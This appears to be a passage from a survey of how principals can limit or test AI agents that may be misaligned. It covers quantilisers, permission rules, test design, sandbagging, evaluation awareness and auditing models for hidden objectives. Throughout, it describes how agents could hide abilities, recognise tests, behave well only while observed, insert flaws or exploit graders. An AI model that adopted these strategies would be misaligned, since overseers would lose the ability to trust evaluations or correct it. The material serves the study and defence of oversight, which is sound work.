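Later methods for language models monitor training for signs of over-optimisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. In tests on Llama2-7B, a small language model from Meta, stopping this way produced substantially better responses than training to the end with an ordinary reward model. It also did better than adding a KL penalty, which the paper attributes to the penalty restricting how the policy can change. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. GPT-4 judged the responses in the Llama tests, so the comparison may partly reflect its preferences.

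*EvalStop* (2026) applies early stopping to computing platforms where many customers train models at once. It monitors a model's scores on separate evaluations and stops the run when they indicate that the reward has become a poor guide. In a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many hacking ones. The test used no real training runs. The method also relies on the evaluations staying close to true value, which becomes less likely if developers start using them to choose models.

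### Sampling from good ordinary actions

A principal can also avoid extreme behaviour by not always choosing the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduced, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction.

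The main attraction is a limit on expected harm that doesn't require the principal to know what the harm is. If the fraction is *f*, every action in the top group becomes 1/*f* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/*f*, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/*f*) × expected cost of an ordinary action

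Sampling from the top 10% can therefore do at most 10 times as much harm as acting normally, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

For example, suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 million, so the average loss is $100. Sampling from the top 10% of actions by proxy score would raise this to at most $1,000. But if the disastrous action had the highest score, sampling from the top 0.01% would choose it every time.

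A quantiliser achieves the highest average proxy score of any method with the same guarantee. To keep that guarantee against every possible cost, a method can't make any action more than 1/*f* times as likely as before. Within that limit, the average score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get the full increase, as they do under a quantiliser. Best-of-*n* selection offers a similar guarantee, since it makes no response more than *n* times as likely. The KL penalty limits the average change in a policy but not the change for each response, so a rare and harmful response with a high enough reward can become thousands of times as likely.

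A quantiliser's safety and usefulness depend on the ordinary actions it samples from. If those actions are already dangerous, sampling from the top 10% could cause up to ten times their expected harm, which may be unacceptable. If they are safe but almost never solve the problem, the top 10% will mostly fail too, and the principal has to choose a smaller fraction, which weakens the guarantee. For example, a coding agent that already deletes files without permission would be a poor source of ordinary actions.

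The limit also weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual actions in a row. Sampling each action separately from the top 10% could make each one 10 times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely. Sampling from the top 10% of complete plans would make the sequence at most 10 times as likely, but the principal would need to be able to score whole plans in advance.

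The principal also has to control the sampling, because a proxy-seeking agent that chose its own actions would have no reason to pick at random from the top 10% when it could take the best one. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Permission rules

The most familiar limit on deployed agents is a rule that restricts the range of actions they may take. The same rule can apply to every agent, but someone has to write it, and the rules ordinary users write may leave much undecided.

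Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this question with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

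One group approved or refused every action. A second group used an automatic reviewer, a language model that allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that were overreach. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

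| Result | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points compared with approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap compared with the automatic reviewer was less certain and did not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

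Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Users had approved 133 of them, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. In the worked example, an "ask" rule would be a cap that the agent can exceed whenever the user agrees.

Some of this caution about fixed rules was reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also a ride to the airport that the task required. No assigned task needed private information, although the participants couldn't know that in advance. If all 35 people in the group had chosen "never" for it, they would have blocked all 70 attempts to read their bank transactions or private messages without hindering any task. Only 10 did, and 36 of the attempts went ahead.

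It is harder to say why people who set their own rules approved more overreach when asked. They saw requests only for categories they had marked "ask", so their approvals can't be compared directly with those of the other groups. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, although the original sample alone showed a similar gap.

The study also counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the user approved it. That standard is debatable. Every participant in the rule-writing group who was asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many people would consider the call helpful. The group also had the highest approval rate for all seven actions. But the study put nobody's real money or messages at risk, and people might be stricter if it did.

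Even a firm rule needs software that recognises which actions it covers. Yan built a system in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs and assigns the tool to categories of consequence. In a simulated test of "never" rules, using ordinary descriptions rather than ones written to deceive it, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

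### Limiting the information an agent receives

An agent that only gives advice can still do harm, but a principal can limit that harm by controlling what the agent sees. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a medical decision in which treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating a patient who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The principal knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones.

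The principal chooses which patient attributes to show an AI system, which then reports how the need for treatment varies with them. The principal treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. An aligned system reports truthfully, while a misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible. The principal already knows the overall share of patients who need treatment, so the misaligned system's figures have to be consistent with that share, or the lie would be obvious.

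Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the principal reveals an attribute that 30% of patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment, and the principal gains 0.3 per patient. In the worst case, none of them need it, the misaligned system claims that they all do, and the principal loses 0.3. The system can't trick the principal into treating the other 70%, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be 35% of all patients, more than the known 30%.

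An attribute that only 10% of patients have would limit both the gain and the loss to 0.1. The possible gain and loss always change by the same amount, so partial disclosure has no special advantage here. The principal should reveal the more informative attribute if the chance of misalignment is below one half, and nothing if it is above. The threshold is one half because a right treatment does as much good as a wrong one does harm. If the harm were three times as large, the threshold would be one quarter.

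When between one-third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, a misaligned system has more ways to lie. Suppose 40% need treatment and the revealed attribute picks out exactly those patients. The system can claim that none of them need it and that two-thirds of the others do. The principal then treats the 60% who don't need it and loses 0.6, whereas an aligned system would produce a gain of 0.4. Revealing an attribute that just under 20% of patients have rules out this lie and limits the gain or loss to about 0.2.

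Partial disclosure is now useful. If *a* is the chance that the system is misaligned, full disclosure is worth 0.4 − *a* and partial disclosure is worth about 0.2 − 0.4*a*. Full disclosure is best if *a* is below one-third, and partial disclosure is best if *a* is between one-third and one-half. If *a* is above one-half, the principal should reveal nothing.

These thresholds are much more tolerant than the worked example, where a 20% share of proxy-seeking agents was enough to make uncapped delegation worse than using no agent. This is because the principal loses at most 1 per patient from a bad recommendation, while harm in the worked example grows with the square of effort.

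The model is pessimistic in giving the principal a misaligned system that knows everything and wants to hurt them, since a proxy-seeking agent merely neglects what its score leaves out. The analysis also assumes that the principal can find an attribute of almost any desired rarity and check how common it is. A hospital might manage this with patient records, but it is hard to see how a user could with a coding agent, which needs to read most of a project to be useful.

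### Whether to delegate at all

If no available limit is good enough, the principal can do the work itself. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should delegate to an agent whose values may differ from its own. They consider the agent's alignment, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems the agent has access to but the principal doesn't.

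One proven result is that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. Suppose that, even after learning everything about the agent's beliefs and values, the principal would still prefer one action and the agent another. Then the principal should not delegate the choice between those two actions. An agent can therefore be trusted with every decision only if there are no such disagreements.

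Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always does. Bob can look in another box first and rule out one of the three values. If he shared her aims, his decisions would be worth 2.33 to her. But Bob values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her, and his decisions are worth only 1.92. Alice should open the box herself, because Bob's bias takes away 0.42 while his information adds only 0.33, although a slightly smaller bias could reverse the answer.

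An agent's access to more options can make up for a larger conflict of interest. In another example, Alice has access to three kinds of box, and she expects 0.67 from a box chosen at random. Bob has the same beliefs and aims, but he also has access to two better kinds, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice would gain from delegating to him even if he kept 1 for himself each time.

The formula that Herrmann and colleagues propose for such comparisons counts a missed gain as a loss, so it should be used with care. In a third example, they conclude that Alice should pay Bob $50 to decide for her, but his decisions are worth only about $23 to her before the fee, so she would lose money. A principal comparing two sets of opportunities would do better to compare their expected values directly.

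Greater reach can also make delegation worse, because an agent with more options has more ways to do harm. If a company gives a coding agent access to its live systems, the agent can fix more problems but also do more damage. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error whether delegation is worthwhile, but they recognise that this is less suitable when mistakes could do serious harm. This approach also works only if the agent keeps behaving as it did during the trial.

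## Tests before deployment and what they reveal

A principal can test an agent before giving it real work to try to learn its type. In the worked example, knowing the type increases the value per task by at most 0.8 over the 5.0 achieved with the best single cap.

Before deployment, the principal could give each agent one practice task, drawn at random from its ordinary work, with the cap of 13.3 in force, and then study the task closely enough to learn whether it was light or heavy. On a light task, a faithful agent stops at 5 and a proxy-seeking agent continues to 13.3, so the principal learns each agent's type. It can then remove the cap for faithful agents and lower it to 8 for the others, which gives an expected value of 5.8 per task. On a heavy task, both types work up to 13.3, so the principal learns nothing about their type, keeps the cap and expects 5.0. Light and heavy tasks are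 equally common, so the test raises the expected value from 5.0 to 5.4.

The principal would get the full 5.8 if it could identify a light task in advance. If it never learned the kind of task, it would get about 5.3, because a faithful agent on a heavy task could also exert an effort of 13.3.

These gains disappear if proxy-seeking agents imitate faithful ones during the test. Every agent then stops at 5 on a light task, and the expected value returns to 5.0. Even if only half of the proxy-seeking agents do this, the principal can get at most about 5.1.

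A principal that didn't suspect the imitation would do worse than with no test. It would remove the cap from every agent that passed on a light task, and would then average −7 from that group and −1 overall. The proxy-seeking agents would benefit, since working without a cap earns them 20 per task in score minus cost, compared with 7.2 under a cap of 8.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

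Bergemann and colleagues analyse tests of this kind for agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. They treat anything the developer observes before setting permissions as the agent's *report* of its type. The report can be a test score, an interview answer or a record of good conduct during a trial period. An agent misreports when it behaves like a different type, for instance by acting better aligned or less able than it is.

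The main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A model that can find a flaw in a program can pretend to have missed it, but a model that can't find the flaw cannot pass the test. A high score therefore proves at least that much ability, while a low score proves little. An agent can, however, fake its aims. In the worked example, a proxy-seeking agent can do everything a faithful agent can, so it can always produce the same test result.

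The developer commits in advance to a scheme that sets permissions and rewards based on the agent's reports. A theorem called the revelation principle shows that any result the developer can achieve with some scheme can also be achieved with one in which the agent states its type, the developer recommends a plan of action, and the agent does best by being honest and following the plan. The developer therefore only needs to consider schemes of this kind.

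The revelation principle holds because any scheme can be replaced by one that asks for the agent's type and then carries out the strategy that type would have used in the original. Lying in the new scheme has the same effect as imitating another type in the old one, and the agent had already found that it gained nothing by doing that. Developers therefore need to consider only schemes that give the agent no reason to lie about its type, though the theorem doesn't mean that they can take an agent's word for it under any scheme.

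The developer has to ensure honesty and obedience together, because an agent can lie and then disobey. Suppose that some coding agents can operate live servers and others can't, and the developer blocks server commands only for agents that show this ability. An able agent that reports honestly can't gain by disobeying, because the block stops it. An able agent that hides its ability and then does the simple work meant for weaker agents also gains nothing. But if it hides its ability and then disobeys, it reaches the servers. In this example, the developer can easily prevent that by blocking the commands for every agent, since the weaker agents couldn't use them anyway.

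Rewards can't always make every type of agent report honestly. Suppose several types form a ring in which each pretends to be the next, and their gains from lying add up to more than zero. A bonus for a particular report is worth the same to the type that makes it honestly and the type that makes it falsely, so the bonuses cancel out of the total. At least one type will therefore lie whatever the bonuses are. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend only on reports and actions, a plan of behaviour is achievable exactly when no ring has a positive total, either among types or among the actions an agent chooses after its report.

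### When permissions depend on test scores

Bergemann and colleagues apply this framework to sandbagging by extending their model of caps, in which the agent's preferred action exceeds the right one by the amount of its bias. In the extended model, the agent also has an ability, the highest action it can take. The developer knows how bias varies with ability, but must learn the ability from a test that the agent can deliberately fail.

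If the developer knew an agent's ability, the best cap would be the lower of that ability and 1 minus the agent's bias. The table applies this rule to two of the paper's patterns of bias.

| Ability | Bias, if abler agents are less biased | Best cap | Bias, if abler agents are more biased | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

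If more capable agents are less biased, the best cap is looser for them. The most capable agent shows what it can do, because sandbagging would only get it a tighter cap. The weaker, more biased agents might prefer a looser cap, but they can't pass the harder test needed to get it. Permissions tied to test results therefore work as well as if the developer knew every agent's type.

If bias increases with ability, the most able agent should get a cap of 0.70. But it could get a cap of 0.78, which is closer to what it wants, by performing like an agent with an ability of 0.8. The developer wants caps to fall for the most able agents, but can prevent this underperformance only with caps that never fall as scores rise. The best compromise is a single cap for all agents, which the developer could have set without testing them. That cap is about 0.75 if all abilities between 0.5 and 1 are equally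 common.

Bias might also be highest among moderately capable agents. In that case, the developer should put those agents under the same cap and give more freedom to agents that prove they are more capable.

Nobody knows which pattern fits real systems, and Bergemann and colleagues don't claim to. They note that leading AI companies require stricter safeguards for models that show more dangerous capabilities. A model that expects those safeguards to restrict something it would otherwise do has a reason to score badly on capability tests. The researchers cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of knowledge.

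The favourable result depends on ability reliably indicating bias. If two agents are equally able but only one is biased, as in the worked example, the biased agent can pass every test the other can.

### Agents that behavioural tests cannot separate

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, preprint, October 2026) gives conditions under which no test of behaviour, however thorough, can expose an agent's pretence.

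Mahran describes an agent by which inputs it can tell apart. Suppose agent B can distinguish every pair of inputs that agent C can. B can then reproduce C's behaviour exactly. In the proof, B sorts inputs into the same groups as C and gives C's reply to each group. If B does this, no evaluator that sees only behaviour can distinguish the two agents.

The theorem has several premises:

- An agent's reply depends only on the current input, as the agent perceives it. The agent carries no memory from one test item to the next, and any randomness counts as part of the input.
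- B can turn what it perceives into whatever reply the imitation requires.
- The evaluator tests B as it is, without retraining or altering it.

An agent that can tell two inputs apart can imitate one that can't, but not the reverse. An agent that can't tell them apart has to give both the same reply, so an evaluator can catch it by trying both and requiring different replies.

In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The agent has to return a solution that the judge can't tell from the original, and the judge reads only the final answer. One agent can follow the reasoning but hides this by always returning a valid solution with the right answer. A second agent can read only the answers, and its replies are identical to the first agent's. A third agent misreads 8 as 3, so it fails. If the judge treated failure as a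 sign of concealment, it would accuse the honest agent that misreads numbers and clear the one hiding an ability.

Adding another judge that reads the reasoning makes the concealing agent fail on every flawed solution, but the agent that can't follow reasoning also fails on all of them, so the judges still can't tell the two agents apart.

Part of the theorem is almost true by definition, since two agents can't be told apart by their replies if those replies never differ. The more useful part is about which agents can imitate which others, and it supports Bergemann and colleagues' assumption that abilities can be hidden but not faked. But the theorem shows only that a suitable imitation exists. To produce it, a real model would need accurate information about the weaker agent's behaviour, including its mistakes, and the ability to compute the right replies. An imperfect imitation wouldn't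 prove concealment either, because it could look like the behaviour of some other honest agent.

Evaluators can also change the model, a case the theorem does not cover. Mahran describes experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the parameters of models told to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability.

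If a proxy-seeking agent imitated a faithful one on every input, in deployment as well as in tests, the principal would lose nothing. The imitation is harmful only if the agent stops it after the test, and to do that the agent needs some sign that the test is over. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) lists possible signs, such as the structure of the prompt, the available tools and the formatting. If any of these differs between tests and deployment, a capable agent can in principle use it to decide how to behave. Making the test harder doesn't help as long as the agent can still recognise it.

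### Tests that the agent cannot recognise

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study what a principal can achieve if the agent cannot tell a test from real work. The agent is either aligned or misaligned, and it chooses between a good action and a bad one. Their results hold for a range of payoffs, and the following numbers are one illustration:

| | Not deployed | Deployed, good action | Deployed, bad action |
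|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Aligned agent | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Misaligned agent | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The game proceeds as follows:

1. The principal chooses a number of tests and a rule for deciding whether to deploy the agent.
2. The agent, which knows its own type, chooses an action in each test. These actions have no direct effect on anyone's payoff.
3. The principal applies the rule.
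4. If the principal deploys the agent, it faces the same choice again, and this time the payoffs are real.

An agent that knew when it was being tested would take the good action during the test, whatever its type. A misaligned agent would take the bad action after deployment, so the test would reveal nothing about the agent's type.

The principal can prevent this by making tests look exactly like real work and wiping the agent's memory after each one, for example by starting every episode from the same saved copy. The agent knows the rules but not whether the current episode is a test, so it has to take the good action with the same probability, *p*, every time.

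Suppose there is one test, and the principal deploys the agent if it takes the good action. A misaligned agent passes with probability *p* and, once deployed, earns −*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average. Its expected payoff is therefore

*p*(4 − 5*p*)

If the agent never takes the good action, it never gets deployed and earns nothing. If it always does, it gets deployed but loses 1. Its best choice is *p* = 0.4.

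Testing an agent before deployment helps the principal in two ways. A misaligned agent fails the test 60% of the time, which Chen and colleagues call the *screening effect*. If it passes, it takes the good action 40% of the time once deployed, which they call the *disciplining effect*. If 20% of agents are misaligned, a single test raises the value of deployment to the principal from 0.60 to 0.78.

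### What more tests add

Suppose there are *N* tests and the principal deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in all of them. If *R* is the misaligned agent's payoff from the bad action, its best choice is

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1)

| Number of tests | Good actions by a misaligned agent | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.78 |
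| 5 | 67% | 13% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.80 |

More tests make a misaligned agent more careful, because any given episode is more likely to be a test. They also give it more chances to reveal itself, and this second effect is always larger. The agent's share of good actions never exceeds 80%, the point at which deployment would be worth nothing to it, so a long series of tests catches it almost every time. The principal's expected value approaches 0.80, which is what it would get if it could identify misaligned agents and turn them away.

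The principal can do even better with a more lenient rule, such as running many tests and deploying any agent that takes the good action in at least 79% of them. A misaligned agent would then behave well just over 79% of the time and almost certainly pass. As the threshold approaches 80%, the value of a misaligned agent to the principal approaches 0.6, and the overall value approaches 0.92.

This rule works only if the principal will actually reject an agent that falls short. By that point, the principal has reason to think that even a misaligned agent is worth deploying, so it would be tempted to ignore the result. An agent that expected this would have no reason to behave well. Without a binding commitment, the principal can't get more than 0.80, although with these payoffs it needs only two tests to get that much.

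A principal that can't wipe the agent's memory could instead keep the number of tests secret. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, and one bad action rules out deployment, a misaligned agent does best by taking the bad action at once. There is only a 1 in 100 chance that it has already been deployed, so the principal nearly always catches it. But the principal has to keep its promise to deploy at the randomly chosen moment, even if it has run no tests. Chen and colleagues prove that, without such a commitment, tests add nothing if the agent remembers them, because it knows it has been deployed once the longest possible series of tests has ended.

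These results assume that a misaligned agent would rather not work at all than take the good action. If it prefers good behaviour to no deployment, the principal can make it behave well every time. For example, if the good action earned the misaligned agent 1 instead of −1, three tests would be enough.

The proxy-seeking agent in the worked example is of this milder kind, because it still earns something when it works only as hard as a faithful agent. Suppose the principal keeps the cap of 13.3, gives one test that the agent can't recognise, and withdraws any agent that does too much on a light task. An agent that always works up to the cap survives only if the test is heavy, so its expected score minus cost is 5.6 per task. If it stops at 5 on light tasks, it always survives and can expect 7.9. It therefore behaves like a faithful agent, and the principal gets 5.7 from every agent, compared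 with 5.0 when agents can recognise the test.

Here too, the principal has to carry out its threat to withdraw an exposed agent. Under a cap of 8, that agent is still worth 4 per task, which the principal gives up by withdrawing it. If the agent expects the cap instead of withdrawal, it earns 9.2 by always working up to the limit and has no reason to hold back.

### How reassuring a long series of passes is

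*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, August 2025) applied the same reasoning to a coding assistant. In its example, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and has the goal of inserting security flaws. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if they reveal no such flaws, then uses it 10,000 times.

Suppose a misaligned assistant strategically chooses how often to insert flaws, can't recognise the tests and gains nothing from secure code. Its best choice is to insert a flaw in about one in 1,000 tasks. It then passes every test 37% of the time, and goes on to insert about 10 flaws once deployed. A clean record therefore lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to about 27%. A simple analysis might instead assume that a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw in 1% of tasks,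 whatever the circumstances. A clean record would then be very reassuring, because such an assistant would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing every test.

Both calculations also assume the company notices every flaw during testing. If the assistant can do harm in a way that looks like good work, it will choose that method, and the tests won't reveal the harm. Chen and colleagues recognise that this is a serious limitation for long, complex tasks, which are hard to simulate and check.

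### When the agent has clues

Few tests perfectly copy real work, so the agent will usually have some idea of whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that a long series of tests still catches almost every misaligned agent if any clue that could appear at work also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. Clues can strongly suggest that the agent is doing real work, as long as they never prove it.

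With the payoffs above, a misaligned agent would lose more from deployment than it gained if it took the good action more than 80% of the time after every clue. So after at least one clue, it must take the bad action at least 20% of the time. In a long enough series of tests, that clue will come up often enough for the principal to see a bad action.

Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests but mistakes the rest for real work, and it misbehaves whenever it thinks the work is real. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in 100 tests. An agent that recognises 90% of tests has about the same chance in just 10. Testing can therefore still catch an agent that is better at recognising tests, but it takes more tests to do so.

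The result changes if some clues appear only in deployment. For example, an agent might be able to confirm that a payment has gone through. It can then behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it sees an unmistakable sign that the task is real. With the same payoffs, this strategy is worthwhile if more than one real task in five contains such a sign. The agent can then pass every test and still do harm in deployment, and Kovařík and colleagues point out that running more tests makes no difference.

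### Whether models recognise tests

Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research showing that frontier models do this better than chance and are more sensitive to tests of safety than of capability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that the ability grows with model size in several families of open-weight models.

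Models that recognise a test don't necessarily behave differently. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) compared how 25 models comply when they believe they are under observation and when they don't, and found a gap above 1% in only five. Another team found that models that say they are in a test behave much like those that don't. In the worked example, this would mean that few proxy-seeking agents currently imitate faithful ones and a simple test keeps most of its value. But the evidence comes from models that companies had already trained and released, and a model that hid its aims well would show no gap in such a study.

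Measurements of whether models recognise tests also have weaknesses. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model reads a transcript and judges whether it comes from a test or from real use. About three-quarters of the 413 test transcripts are chats, while 44% of the 333 real ones are coding sessions. The benchmark separates the two kinds, which matters because a model that simply labelled every chat a test and every coding session real would be right 62% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* similarly warns that methods for detecting recognition inside a model may be detecting the format of the prompt instead.

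A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Bergemann and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 can distinguish tests from deployment when asked, but rarely says it is being tested when the tests are more realistic.

Chen and colleagues' result can hold even if models recognise tests more often than chance, as long as they sometimes mistake tests for real work. It matters more for the theory whether models ever see conclusive evidence that a task is real. None of these studies measures how often real tasks contain a sign that no test could reproduce. Models' ability to recognise tests already causes practical problems, however. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

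Kovařík and colleagues consider the objection that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real work. They reply that this is speculation about future methods and models. More capable AI will help developers build realistic tests, but it will also be better at spotting them, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster. Some critics expect testing to become useless against very advanced AI and to create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence for that is far from conclusive too.

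They also argue that developers shouldn't wait for clearer evidence of deception, since successful deception might leave none. They advise designing tests on the assumption that the model may adjust its behaviour to pass, unless there is compelling evidence that it can't. This evidence also has to rule out adaptation without any understanding. In one experiment they describe, researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from evolving to reproduce quickly by checking their rate of reproduction at set times. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

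## Searching a trained model for a hidden objective

The developer of an AI agent can examine its motives much more closely than an employer can examine an employee's. The developer has the agent's training data, its *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) and its *activations* (the numbers the network calculates as it processes text). The weights and activations may differ even between two agents that behave identically in every test. The developer can also restart the agent from the same saved copy as often as needed, so a clumsy question in one test doesn't affect the agent's answers in the next.

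It is hard to tell whether this access reveals a real agent's type, because nobody knows the true type to check against. Researchers therefore run *auditing games*, in which they plant an objective in a model and ask investigators who don't know the objective to identify it.

### A model that exploits its grader

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even where the reward models are wrong, so it closely resembles a proxy-seeking agent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages of training for a version based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5:

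1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but one was an aversion to advising users to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

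The model was never trained to act on the other five, so if it does, it has learned something more general than a set of specific behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model and three found the objective. The teams used several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) singles out sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable features. Four results are too few to show which kinds of access mattered most, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the objective.

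AI investigators can sometimes find a model's hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI investigator solved the auditing game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%. Both rates may overstate the investigators' ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop them. The most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and methods for reading activations.

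Those two kinds of evidence may have been less separate than they look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as another way to find the planted documents.

### Searching the training data

An investigator usually starts with an odd behaviour, searches the training data by meaning for text that could have taught it, and then returns to the model to test the explanation. In the auditing game, a search for "reward model" in the right part of the data finds the Oxford documents almost at once. AI investigators did better with only the early training data, which contained these documents, than with all the training data. When they had both early and later data, they mostly searched the later data, apparently because they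 expected bad behaviour to come from later training.

False positives arise mainly because a match in the training data shows that the model was trained on a text, but not what it learned from it. A large model's training data contain many accounts of cheating and deception, and most of them probably don't affect its aims. The investigator therefore needs separate evidence that the matching text influences the model's behaviour.

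A search can also miss something that is there. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, recreated an attack in which someone fine-tunes a model to answer harmful requests, with both the requests and the answers encoded. Anyone who inspected the training data would see only harmless text and what looks like gibberish.

### Reading activations

The simplest method is a *linear probe*. The developer collects labelled text, such as honest and deceptive responses, and records the model's activations on each example. The developer then fits a weighted sum of the activations that is high for one group and low for the other, and applies the same sum to new text.

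A probe can respond to something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game where auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and gave some of the five harmless distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A deception probe correctly flagged one of the underperforming models on many tasks, but it also flagged benign models because of these habits, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust it.

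A developer can use sparse autoencoders without knowing what to look for. They break a model's activations into thousands of features, and a person or another model works out what each feature represents from the text that activates it most strongly. But a feature for one habit, such as putting chocolate in recipes, doesn't show why the model has that habit. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on general text found features for individual habits but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

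The *natural language autoencoder* uses two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. When an investigator asked the model with the planted objective for a recipe and it included chocolate, the descriptions sometimes referred to this as a known reward-model bias. Investigators with this tool could identify the objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the success rate at this task at 12–15%, four to five times the baselines.

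The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read, and these did not become less frequent with training. The descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about specific details, and a statement that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. An investigator can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's aims. The result also depends on which layer of the network the investigator examines. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

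Changing an activation and watching what the model does gives stronger evidence than just reading the activation. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the written description of the model's activations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so its belief about the reward evidently affected its answer, at least in this artificial setting.

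### Asking under altered conditions

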